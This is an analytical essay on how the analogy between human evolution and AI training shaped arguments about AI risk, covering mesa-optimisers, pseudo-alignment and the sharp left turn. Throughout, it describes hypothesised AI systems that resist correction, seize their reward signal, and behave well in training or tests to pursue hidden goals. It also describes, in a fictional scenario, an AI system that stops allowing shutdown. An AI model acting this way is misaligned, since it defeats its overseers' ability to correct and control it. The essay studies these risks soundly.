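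The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Most final goals give an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and stop anyone from changing that goal. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi could therefore use up everything within reach to build more computers. If people try to correct its goal only after it becomes superintelligent, it may be able to resist them.

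People fit this theory rather badly. Bostrom thought one reason people don't try to stop their values from changing is that they are not well described as maximising a utility function. In *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on giving an AI values, one reader asked why an AI would fit the description so much better. Omohundro would answer that a self-improving system changes itself to fit it better. This is plausible, but it was a prediction about machines that did not yet exist, and humans, the one intelligent species we can examine, provide little support for it.

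### Hens bred for eggs

Yudkowsky's *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), published the same month as his essays on why people want so many things, is about people who use selection for their own purposes. Breeders used to get more eggs by breeding from the hens that laid the most. But a hen in a shared cage can lay more eggs than the others because her body turns food into eggs efficiently or because she has pecked her way to the top at their expense, and the breeders were selecting for both. The resulting hens pecked each other to death unless they had clipped beaks or individual cages.

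William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, studied selective breeding in hens in the 1990s. Freethought Blogs' *How eugenics fails* (2016) describes an experiment in which he kept nine hens to a cage and bred the next generation from the most productive hen in each. The alternative, group selection, is to breed from the most productive groups. Yudkowsky reports that six generations of group selection raised average survival from 160 days to 348, and the mass of eggs per bird from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms. By 58 weeks of age, 20 percent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 percent of a control group and 89 percent of a commercial line with unclipped beaks.

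On these figures, most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since egg mass per day of life rose only from about 33 to 38 grams. The breeders had been losing far more eggs to violence than they could have gained by breeding slightly better layers.

The hens only loosely support claim 1, that selecting for one thing can yield a mind that wants others. The breeders wanted productive farms, but they selected for hens that outlaid their cage-mates, and they got such hens. Their mistake resembles choosing the wrong training objective. With people, the gap is between what evolution selected for and what people want, and it would exist even if someone had chosen inclusive fitness with great care. One reader of the essay said that artificial evolution gives you exactly what your measure of fitness rewards. Another disagreed, because both breeding schemes counted eggs and differed only in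 whether they compared hens or groups.

The case may also be unusual. A third reader pointed out that the experiment was designed to bring out this effect, and that few other farm animals or crops are kept so tightly packed. Breeders of cows and wheat mostly ignore effects on the group, yet yields rise reliably every year. Yudkowsky mentions that milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again. This is good evidence that selecting for a measured trait often gives people roughly what they wanted. It is less reassuring about a very capable AI, because breeders can see when a strain has turned out badly and get rid of it, and a hen can't hide her temper or stop them from removing her.

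Yudkowsky applied the same lesson to the energy company Enron, which fired the bottom 10 percent of its employees each year and ended up rewarding people who cheated or undermined their colleagues. He mainly warned against expecting a few generations of selection to produce anything as impressive as a butterfly, which took 3.85 billion years. An evolutionary biologist replied that he had overstated how slow evolution is, since simple multicellular life can evolve quickly in a laboratory when selection is strong. Yudkowsky thought that evolutionary algorithms on computers also failed on large problems, and that people should be thankful for it. He did not apply the lesson to the goals of a future AI, but someone who doubts that selection will build a powerful AI has little reason to worry about the goals such an AI would have.

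### Selection and reward in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it hopeless to write a superintelligent AI's values by hand if the AI was meant to promote any plausible human value, although critics sometimes describe the book as assuming that programmers would do this. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition would have to end in mathematical operations and memory addresses. He compared values to vision. Finding the pepper jar feels effortless but takes the brain an enormous amount of computation, and our simple-seeming wishes are similarly complex. He called the task of getting values into an AI the "value-loading problem" and went through several ways to attempt it.

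Evolution has produced a creature with human values at least once, so perhaps people could give digital minds those values by repeating the process. Bostrom objected that a powerful search may find something that meets the formal criterion but not the searchers' unstated expectations. A criterion that covered everything they cared about would prevent this, but writing one is the problem they were trying to solve. He also thought evolving human-like minds could involve suffering on the scale found in nature.

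His first objection is that the criterion can leave something out, as with the hens. He could have added that people don't pursue even the criterion that selection did apply to them, but he doesn't do so in discussing this method.

Bostrom also considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible. A backgammon program, for instance, learns to judge which positions are good. Bostrom argued that learning improves such a system's estimates of what leads to reward but does not give it new final values. In his view, insofar as the system has a final goal, that goal is always to maximise future reward. Once it understood the world well enough, it would probably take control of the reward signal itself. This failure is known as *wireheading*, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and ignored food.

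On this point, *Superintelligence* conflicts with the evolution analogy. If reward shapes an agent as selection shaped people, the agent should be an adaptation-executer and want things that accompanied reward during training. Bostrom's agent is instead the equivalent of a fitness-maximiser. His backgammon player might seize the scoreboard, while an adaptation-executer might keep building its favourite positions after the rules had changed and those positions had stopped winning games. Both are dangerous if capable enough, but someone who watched only for interference with the reward signal would miss the adaptation-executer.

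Bostrom suggested that people come to have goals other than reproduction because they begin with simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and inborn dispositions to acquire more. A newly hatched chick, for example, is genetically disposed to become attached to a suitable moving object it meets on its first day, but its genes don't specify which object. Similarly, Harry may come to care about Sally's well-being for its own sake, though he might have loved someone else if they had never met. His genes don't contain the concepts of a person or of well-being, but they build a brain that forms these concepts from experience. Some further mechanism attaches value to them rather than to other concepts, such as that of a flowerpot. People's final goals can therefore contain more information than their whole genome.

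In this account, selection shapes human wants through learning within a lifetime, a step Yudkowsky's essays had mentioned only in passing. Bostrom concluded that copying the human mechanism looked unpromising, because evolution had taken so long to build it and had fitted it to the human brain, but that an artificial substitute might work. He was using evolution as a source of designs and thought its success would be difficult to reproduce.

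### Contraception in two papers from MIRI

The clearest uses of the human example come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, briefly makes the case for AI risk. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so most goals would bring a superintelligent agent into conflict with people, and the agent would have reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. Soares and Fallenstein cite Omohundro for the first step and Bostrom for the last. They also share Yudkowsky's warning against expecting human motives in an AI, whether bad ones like lust for power or good ones like fairness. *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), by the philosopher Steve Petersen, includes the same warning in its summary of Bostrom's argument.

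The human example appears much later in the agenda, in a section on teaching an AI what to value. Suppose people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and it steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. The system may be intelligent enough to realise that nobody wanted this, but Soares and Fallenstein reply that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction "do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent". They caution against anthropomorphising natural selection, but people can evidently understand the process that made them without wanting what it favoured. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) repeats the example in nearly the same words.

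The example assumes claim 1 and adds that the gap between what a mind wants and what it was selected for can persist even when the mind is clever enough to notice it. People have noticed this gap in themselves, and most of them are untroubled by it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made almost the objection this example is meant to answer. *Superintelligence 20* quotes his argument that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that it's hard to see the technical difficulty in getting an AI that understands morality to follow it. He suggested choosing a set of admirable people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people had to be dead so that the AI could not manipulate them, though one member of the reading group pointed out that it might still rewrite their biographies.

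The example of contraception only partly answers Davis. It shows that a mind can understand an aim without adopting it, but not that the link between understanding and adopting is hard to create deliberately, because on Yudkowsky's 2007 account there was no opportunity for selection to produce that link. Developers whose AI already understands ethics are in a better position than selection was, if they can find this understanding inside the system and make the AI act on it.

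Soares's paper is mostly about other difficulties. He argued that if an AI's goal leaves out something important, the AI will push that thing to an extreme. For example, an AI with 1,000 kilograms of material might have the goal of making as many smiling human-shaped objects as possible. At 70 kilograms each it can make 14, but at one gram each it can make a million. The goal doesn't mention size, so the AI makes the figures tiny, and nothing that small is a person whose happiness matters. Soares thought that adding rules one at a time wouldn't help much. If the rules require real humans, the AI may drug them, and if the rules forbid drugs, it may stimulate their brains directly.

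Both papers also mention a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned parts of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This real case of artificial selection had a surprising result, which gives some support to the part of claim 2 about unpredictability. But the radio had no goals, so the surprise was in the means that selection found.

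Since nobody could write down human values by hand, Soares proposed training a system to recognise good outcomes from labelled examples. He worried that it might learn the wrong lesson, as in the story of the tank classifier that learned to recognise the weather. Examples of happy people could teach an AI to value machines that imitate happiness. Tests might not reveal the mistake, because people would probably leave out of the tests whatever they had forgotten to include in the training data. An AI that knew its operators were watching might also pass every test to get out and pursue its real goals. This is nearly the modern form of claim 4. Soares reached it from machine learning and from reasoning about what a clever agent would do, without citing evolution.

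### How much of the case depended on evolution

The table lists what each text uses evolution for. The last column covers the text's argument that AI is dangerous, if it makes one.

| Text | What it takes from evolution | Which claim this supports | Would its risk case stand without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007) | Breeding for the best layers also produced violent hens | Claim 1, loosely | It makes no case about an AI's goals |
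| Omohundro (2008) | Selection removes irrational behaviour that competitors exploit | None | Yes |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | A search can meet its criterion and still disappoint; genes build a mechanism that acquires goals | Claim 1, in part | Yes |
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | People understand why sex evolved and still use contraception | Claim 1 | Yes, but it would lose its main reply to the idea that a clever AI will do what we meant |
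| Soares (2015) | The same example | Claim 1 | Yes, with the same loss |

None of these five texts uses evolution to argue for claim 3, that an AI's own wants will be many and irregular. They are only part of what people wrote about AI risk in these years, and readers who knew Yudkowsky's essays may have had evolution in mind throughout. Still, someone who rejected every comparison between evolution and AI could have accepted the main argument as Omohundro and Bostrom gave it.

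People now disagree about whether the human example was already meant to illustrate the problem of learned goals, in which training gives a system aims that its developers did not choose, or mainly to support complexity of value, the thesis that nobody can compress human values into a simple rule.

Both MIRI papers emphasize the complexity of value and give it as the reason for teaching an AI its values rather than writing them down. But Soares takes that thesis from Yudkowsky's 2011 paper and doesn't try to derive it from the example of contraception. That inference would be strange, because inclusive fitness is a fairly simple criterion, much simpler than human values, and people still don't pursue it. If the example shows anything about AI, it shows that a mind can fail to adopt even a simple target. Reading the example as an argument for the complexity of value fits Yudkowsky's essays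 on the origins of human desires much better than it fits these two papers.

The example therefore contains the problem of learned goals, though Soares and Fallenstein used it for a narrower purpose. They concluded that developers must explicitly construct a system to pursue the intended goals, which assumes that developers can build in a goal once they know what it should be. In the design Soares describes, engineers write the part that chooses the highest-rated action, and only the ratings come from data. By contrast, natural selection produced human planning and human wants together, with no engineer to connect them.

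Soares briefly suggested a system that would also learn the procedure for pursuing goals, as a possible way to build an AI that acts as its operators intend. He thought such a system would have to be very open to correction. He did not mention that natural selection had already done something similar and produced humans, who use contraception.

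## From analogy to a theory of learned optimisers, 2016 to 2019

In the design Soares described in 2015, engineers write the part of an AI that pursues goals. From about 2016, Yudkowsky and a few others asked what would happen if that part instead arose as a by-product of a search for something else. Their main example was human beings. By 2019 the question had developed into a theory about machine learning, and most of the theory's arguments no longer depended on the example.

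### Optimisation daemons

When a process optimises a system very hard, the system may become an optimiser itself. *Optimization daemons*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, probably in 2016, calls such an optimiser a "daemon". The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai posted to an online discussion list in December 2003.

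On this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. Their goals stopped correlating reliably with the copying of DNA once people began to create and share ideas and their abilities grew quickly. Yudkowsky had earlier treated the sudden growth of human abilities and the origin of human desires in separate arguments. Here they form a single account, which illustrates both halves of claim 4.

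In the part of the article about AI, the daemon is created by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, while it works on some system of its own. Today's worry is that a company's training run will create one. In Arbital's example, a daemon takes over the AGI because it wants something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The article proposes four safeguards, at least one of which should hold wherever anything is under heavy optimisation. The optimisation pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, or the search could cover only designs too simple to contain one. The AGI could also understand the problem well enough to avoid it, or ensure that any thinking subsystems it creates share its goals and safety features. The last two assume that developers already have a capable AI with the right goals.

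Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, applied a similar idea to prediction. In 2016 he argued that the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, may be "malign". This prior is a method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, with each extra binary digit halving a program's weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the worry that some of these programs contain agents with preferences of their own, who would try to influence the predictions. The argument is about an ideal, because nobody can run every possible program. It is also disputed, and one critic writes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that it never made sense to them.

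Christiano's *Open question* (2018) is closer to ordinary machine learning. If developers search for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and use it to predict the future, they may get a daemon that predicts well only because it has realised that bad predictors don't survive. Under different conditions, it may make "predictions" that serve its own goals at the developers' expense. Christiano didn't know whether this was a real problem, and the uncertainty troubled him because he wanted a strong argument that alignment was solved, not just a method that seemed to work.

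### The values of a bacterium

John Wentworth's *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (2018) used evolution to ask what an AI should aim for. It challenges anyone with a method for aligning an AI with human values to put some *E. coli* under a microscope, zoom in on four or five cells, and, acting as the AI, use the method to satisfy those cells' values.

Wentworth rejects the obvious answer, which is to help the cells reproduce as fast as possible, because selection favoured reproduction but the cells have only "frozen-in" tendencies that approximated it in some environments. People likewise want an AI to serve what they value, not to maximise their fitness. Wentworth answers the objection that bacteria have no consistent values by saying that people don't have them either.

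One reader took the challenge literally and proposed isolating each of the cell's 1,000 to 4,000 proteins and listing its effects. A condition with many causes and few further effects would probably be one of the cell's ends rather than a means. The reader admitted that this assumes a cell's behaviour reflects its values. Another reader thought the comparison with people failed. A person can choose which of several slightly wiser versions of themselves to trust, and that version can choose again, but nobody can start this process with a bacterium. This objection seems right, so an alignment method that relies on people's ability to reflect could fail Wentworth's test and still work for people.

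The test belongs with the earlier writing on the complexity of value. It relies on claim 1 about people to specify which goal an AI should have, and leaves open whether training would give it that goal.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) took up the question about training in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with support from MIRI. Evan Hubinger had also worked on theoretical AI safety with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him about the paper. The paper drops the word "daemon" because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and made the learned optimiser sound human.

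"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a design that worked was done by the person who designed it. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier generally doesn't optimise anything itself.

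A training process such as gradient descent is a *base optimiser*. It searches for parameters that do well on the training objective, called the *base objective*. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective it uses to choose its outputs is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The mesa-optimiser is the network itself, not a smaller agent inside it.

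Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as one optimisation nested inside another:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters and π is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. E is an average over situations, and "arg max" means the value that makes the quantity after it largest. So the base optimiser selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective, O_base, and the mesa-optimiser selects the policy that scores highest on O_mesa, the mesa-objective those parameters encode. O_base scores only the policy, not O_mesa itself. The formula assumes that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for its objective, which no real system would quite do.

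In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. Parameters that encode "reach a door" and parameters that encode "reach something red" score equally well in training, like the two eating rules before the sweetener arrived. If the doors are then blue and some other objects are red, an agent with the second goal will navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

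More informative training doesn't always help. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else can turn it on, and the reward is for light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that wants light and one that wants button presses will both press as often as they can, so training that scores only behaviour will score them the same.

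*Outer alignment*, the match between the base objective and what the developers intend, is a separate problem from *inner alignment*, the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The hens bred for eggs were mostly a failure of outer alignment, because the breeders selected for the wrong thing.

People using contraception are the standard illustration of an inner failure. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers. They don't count plants as mesa-optimisers, because plants only carry out rules that evolution has already selected. By the same standard, Wentworth's bacteria would have no mesa-objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say the comparison is only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. The examples of the doors and the lamp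 make the same logical point without the evolutionary analogy.

### What would favour a mesa-optimiser

Tic-tac-toe doesn't need an optimiser, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess is harder to reduce to rules, and the best programs in 2019 searched through possible moves, though their developers had written the search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a system that has learned to search when the situations it faces are diverse, and they use a toy model to explain why.

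Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of the budget. The remainder goes into tuning the network's policy, spread over all N situations. The total optimisation available in each situation is then

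(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should settle on the x that makes this largest. The division by N applies only to the tuning, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, a network with no search gets 1,000 bits in each, and the best amount of search raises that only to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, search raises it from 100 bits to 125. With 1,000 kinds, devoting all of P to search raises it from 10 bits to 100. The choice of x² is invented for this example, and the paper says that its model rests on many questionable simplifications.

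The paper's example from biology is that selection is spread over a huge range of environments, so plants get simple rules, while an animal with a brain can work out what to do on the spot. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because it is one interpretation of events that had already happened.

Compression could also favour search. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes, so training that favours short descriptions might find the method even with only one maze to train on. Predicting people may have a similar effect, since people often plan, and a network that models their planning could reuse the same computation to make its own plans. A penalty on computing time, however, would discourage search. Gradient descent also improves a network by small steps, so it may never reach an optimiser that is useless until most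 of its parts are in place.

Evolution and deep learning differ in how strongly they favour compression, which weakens the analogy between them. Selection shapes a brain only through DNA, which creates pressure to compress the brain's design. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, with no such bottleneck. As the paper acknowledges, deep learning therefore partly lacks the pressure that may have helped turn human ancestors into planners.

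### How the goals could come apart

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They illustrate most varieties of pseudo-alignment with a cleaning robot.

| What the robot pursues | Why it cleans in training | What it may do later | The paper's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping dusty floors | Sweeping a floor makes it clean | Scatter the dust and sweep again | Side-effect alignment |
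| Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | Vacuum the soil out of a potted plant | Instrumental alignment |
| Less stuff in existence | It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stop cleaning once it learns the truth | Suboptimality alignment |

The robot that pursues sweeping and the one that pursues dust are both cases of *proxy alignment*. Another kind, *approximate alignment*, occurs when a network can't represent the base objective exactly and ends up with an objective close to it.

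The robot that wants less stuff is unusual because it fails when it becomes better informed, even though its surroundings stay the same. In a related case, a system at first knows only a simple, harmless way to get what it wants and later thinks of a more complicated, harmful one. Contraception fits this quite well, though the paper doesn't draw the comparison. People could want sex without wanting a child long before they had a reliable way to prevent pregnancy.

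The paper's best explanation for why training would settle on a proxy is that a proxy saves the system work, as a taste for sweetness does for an animal, because training has already found what usually helps. In the paper's example from evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain has a much easier problem.

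A system may also learn to pursue proxies first, because it has to predict how its actions affect food, for example, before it can benefit from knowing how food affects reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a system that improves in small steps to become good at pursuing proxies and only later, perhaps, to become properly aligned. Yudkowsky's account of human desires relied on a similar order, with rewards first and reasoning later, and the argument about proxies gives at least an informal reason to expect that order in machines.

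The paper gives mixed support to claim 3, that such a mind's wants will be many and irregular. Complex environments offer more proxies and more reason to use them. But training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a pseudo-aligned objective can be simpler than a correct one because it is less constrained. The result could as easily be one crude goal as many irregular ones.

The human case is also special in a way that bears on claim 1, because early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness and their senses gave them no evidence from which to learn it. An AI that learns from data about its own task and how developers judge it has much better access to the base objective than any hominid had to inclusive fitness. This should make the right goal easier to acquire, but according to the paper it also makes a worse failure possible.

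### Deceptive alignment

A system can learn the base objective without adopting it as its own goal. If it knows that training will change it whenever it scores badly, and it wants to achieve its current goal in the long run, it has a reason to score well until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

They illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training covers only the first two rounds, and if the robot goes to B in either, training changes its goal to A from then on. A robot that heads straight for B reaches it once, while one that goes to A twice and then switches reaches B three times. Even if the robot can't tell which round it is in, it does better by going to B some of the time than by always going to A.

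A system will score well in training for strategic reasons only if its goal extends beyond the next change to its parameters, it has some idea of what it is being selected for, and it expects the threat of modification to end eventually. Once its strategic score is perfect, further training puts little pressure on its real goal, which may become fixed. The system would also look for signs that training was over. This gives a mechanism for the part of claim 4 that most worries people who test AI, because the system would behave well in tests to serve its hidden goal.

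The paper also lists considerations on the other side. Planning a deception takes computation that an honestly aligned system could spend on its task, and training might correct the goal before the system understood enough to protect it. It was unknown how the considerations on both sides would balance out.

The argument about deception depends entirely on reasoning about training, and evolution contributes very little to it. Hubinger and colleagues mention that people discovered natural selection by studying the world, and suggest that an AI could discover its training in the same way. But selection doesn't rewrite a living person's desires when they use contraception, so people never had a reason to hide those desires from it.

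### Concepts without a trained example

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls its work "still only speculative". It reports no experiments and gives no example of a trained network that anyone had shown to be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues left out examples deliberately, because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and thought producing it earlier would take an artificial set-up. The closest existing work was on networks that seemed to have learned their own learning procedure.

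It would have been difficult to check whether a trained system was an optimiser, because that depends on its internal workings, which researchers could barely read, and nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, and said that this needed further study. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which trained systems competently pursue the wrong goal, came later and often did not examine whether the system contained a search.

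People fit the 2019 definition only partly. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, which retells the theory for a general audience, Scott Alexander suggests that his planning competes with older instincts and sometimes loses, and that an AI which learned reflexes before it learned to plan might also suffer from weakness of will. Such an adaptation-executer would depart from the training objective without being the single-minded searcher that the definition describes.

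### Whether the human case adds anything

Some introductions to the theory went further than the paper and treated human evolution as evidence that inner misalignment is *probable*. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned this a few years later, though he admitted that his argument felt a little sophistical.

If people cared only about preserving their genes, then by analogy training might produce AI systems that care only about preserving their parameters. Such systems would have obvious reasons to resist their developers. He asked why it should alarm us that people care about other things, if it would be more alarming to find that they cared only about their genes.

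Garfinkel also found some human motives mildly reassuring. Selection penalised people who set themselves on fire, and people now strongly want to avoid burning. It usually penalised random violence, and most people find it very hard to kill. That aversion varies between people and weakens with unfamiliar methods, such as drone strikes. But if developers want AI systems that don't kill, the human case suggests that rewarding peaceful behaviour may achieve a fair part of that aim.

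The comparison with parameters is the weaker part of Garfinkel's argument. In the usual mapping, inclusive fitness corresponds to the training objective, and an AI devoted to that objective might care about giving true answers or winning games rather than about its own parameters. But Garfinkel was right that a mind's departure from its selection target isn't bad in itself, since Bostrom's reward-seeking agent shows that complete devotion to what training rewards can also be dangerous.

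A commenter answered Garfinkel by restating the worry without appealing to evolution. Training requires certain behaviour in certain situations, and many goals are compatible with that behaviour. If developers train a system to answer truthfully wherever they know the answer, it might become honest, or it might lie whenever they can't check. The commenter then conceded most of Garfinkel's point, and thought that the human case adds hardly any evidence for anyone who accepts this reasoning.

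I think the human case retains a little more value than that. According to the abstract argument, many goals fit the same training record, but this doesn't settle which of them a real process will find. Someone could accept the argument and still expect training to find the intended goal, because that goal is the simplest one that fits. Humans are a counterexample to this hopeful view, since they did not adopt even a target as simple as inclusive fitness. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the argument that human evolution is also the only case we have of a process creating general intelligence. But it is a single counterexample, and evolution had to work through DNA on creatures that had no way to learn what a gene was, so we can infer little from it about how often gradient descent would miss the intended goal.

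The commenter suggested looking for better evidence in language models. Researchers know far more about what a model encountered in training than about how our ancestors lived. They can also train a model in an "ancestral environment" they choose and see how it behaves outside that environment.

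## Evolution as a main argument for AI risk, 2020 to 2023

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on the comparison between evolution and training, but by 2022 Yudkowsky was telling readers to be sceptical of anyone who ignored it. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-3 (2020), a language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks after learning to predict text. Powerful AI had become easier to imagine as a product of training than as a program with a hand-written goal.

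### The dispute about obedience

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic. The transcripts appeared that November. In the first transcript, they moved from discussing obedience to discussing inclusive fitness.

Ngo thought that a mind could have the rough goal of obedience just as easily as the goal of making paperclips. If developers trained an agent on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as the human instinct to explicitly maximise inclusive fitness, which people don't have. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't understand genetic fitness, so it makes sense that they didn't end up aiming at it. Yudkowsky replied that even so, "when you optimize really hard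 on a thing, you get contextual correlates to it". He granted that gradient descent works differently from a search over genes.

Ngo's answer is good because an AI trained on human writing can have the concept of obedience long before anyone rewards it for obeying. Yudkowsky's reply mostly restates the generalisation that Ngo was questioning. Ngo's own example also comes from evolution, since selection gave people a strong and fairly reliable wish to stay alive, though not a wish to spread their genes. Obedience seems more like survival than like spreading genes in one respect, because trainers can reward it when it happens, whereas an act's effect on fitness may take decades to appear. But people also want survival for themselves, and obedience might conflict with whatever else an AI has come to want.

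The two men also drew different lessons from evolution about abilities. Yudkowsky pointed out that our ancestors gained fitness from chipping flint handaxes and scheming against rivals, and that the genes that helped with those tasks also enabled people to build nuclear power plants. He expected AI training to have similar side effects. A system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to one that can drive blue cars, whether or not anyone wanted the second ability. Similarly, he thought a system trained to do very difficult science could easily become capable of taking over the world.

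Ngo thought humans were a special case for two reasons. The genome can hold so little information that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favours general learners who can pursue goals in new situations. Our ancestors also spent their time surviving rather than solving maths problems. Yudkowsky agreed with both observations. Ngo inferred that an AI trained to answer questions might become much better than people at science while remaining less inclined to act on goals of its own, and he took GPT-3 as some evidence for this. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked by combining many shallow memorised patterns, and that an AI powerful enough to matter would probably work differently.

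Later that month, Ngo set out his position in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, beginning with the history of AI. Machines had solved chess and other "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected. This evidence comes from real AI systems, but only on tasks much narrower than running a company or a laboratory.

### Evolution in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. It lists his reasons for expecting that, on the present course, artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. A later version on MIRI's website has 36 numbered items, and four of them (15, 16, 21 and 22) use human evolution.

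Item 16 is the plainest statement of the evolution analogy. Yudkowsky writes that training very hard on an exact loss function doesn't create an AI that represents that function internally and keeps pursuing it in new surroundings. His evidence is that people don't explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, which he calls "the only case we know about". He also argues on theoretical grounds that a realistic search will find systems that merely behave well before it finds ones with the right goal. Yudkowsky is making claim 1 here and also predicting that the same thing will happen again.

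In item 15, Yudkowsky says that people's behaviour still matched inclusive fitness when farming began, which he puts about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year period of rapid human progress. Then, in a very short time for natural selection, people acquired contraception and other new technology, reflected much more on themselves and absorbed much more from their culture. Many of the conditions that had kept their behaviour in line with fitness failed at almost the same time. He expects a sudden gain in an AI's abilities to make many of its developers' safeguards fail at almost the same time too (claim 4).

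The birth records fit part of this account, because the largest measured departures from fitness are recent. But birth rates were falling long before the pill, and the shortfall may have begun with the first herders. If so, the gap between human behaviour and fitness opened in stages. An AI's developers would have a better chance of noticing a gradual gap like this than a sudden one.

In items 21 and 22, Yudkowsky offers a mechanism. When a mind has false beliefs, its predictions fail, and those failures correct it. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that matches the training objective on the training cases but differs elsewhere. He also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which many kinds of training will find, and that alignment with people has no such core. He illustrates both ideas with humans, who reached the Moon using reasoning that evolved on the savannah, but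 whose desires did not stay aligned with inclusive fitness.

Most of the other 32 items do not depend on evolution. For example, human raters make systematic mistakes, and an AI that understood its situation could behave well to deceive them. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that adopted its reward signal as its goal would still be lethal, because it would want permanent control of whatever produces the signal. He therefore expects disaster whether an AI resembles an adaptation-executer or a fitness-maximiser. Without human evolution, however, his list would lose its only real example of a search that produced a general intelligence with the wrong goal.

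He anticipated the reply that gradient descent is less constrained than natural selection by a genome's small capacity. He wrote that readers who make this reply give great weight to evidence from systems that aren't general intelligences and little to the human case, the only one that involves general intelligence. This criticism would be fair against someone who dismissed the human case entirely, but it doesn't establish how much a difference in mechanism should reduce that case's weight. Quintin Pope and others soon argued that the difference was decisive.

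### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gave evolution an even more prominent place. He named his prediction the "sharp left turn" and called the selection of apes for inclusive fitness its "central analogy". One can set out his argument as six steps:

1. Natural selection optimised apes for inclusive fitness.
2. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. This spread their genes, though they couldn't have reasoned about fitness.
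3. Their descendants acquired general reasoning, which worked far outside the conditions in which it evolved.
4. People used this reasoning to serve their existing drives. They invented condoms, and they didn't start eating for the sake of fitness once they understood it.
5. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
6. So once an AI's abilities generalise widely, its good behaviour will by default fail to generalise with them.

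The first four steps are historical claims and, apart from the usual caveats about what selection maximises, are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which the analogy can't establish because the analogy is only as strong as that step.

Soares imagines how the turn might happen at a fictional company, OpenMind, whose developers train AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the developers describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid stripping the landscape bare in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities begin to work in situations far beyond its training. What it learned about not deceiving itself carries over to these situations, but its willingness to let people switch it off does not.

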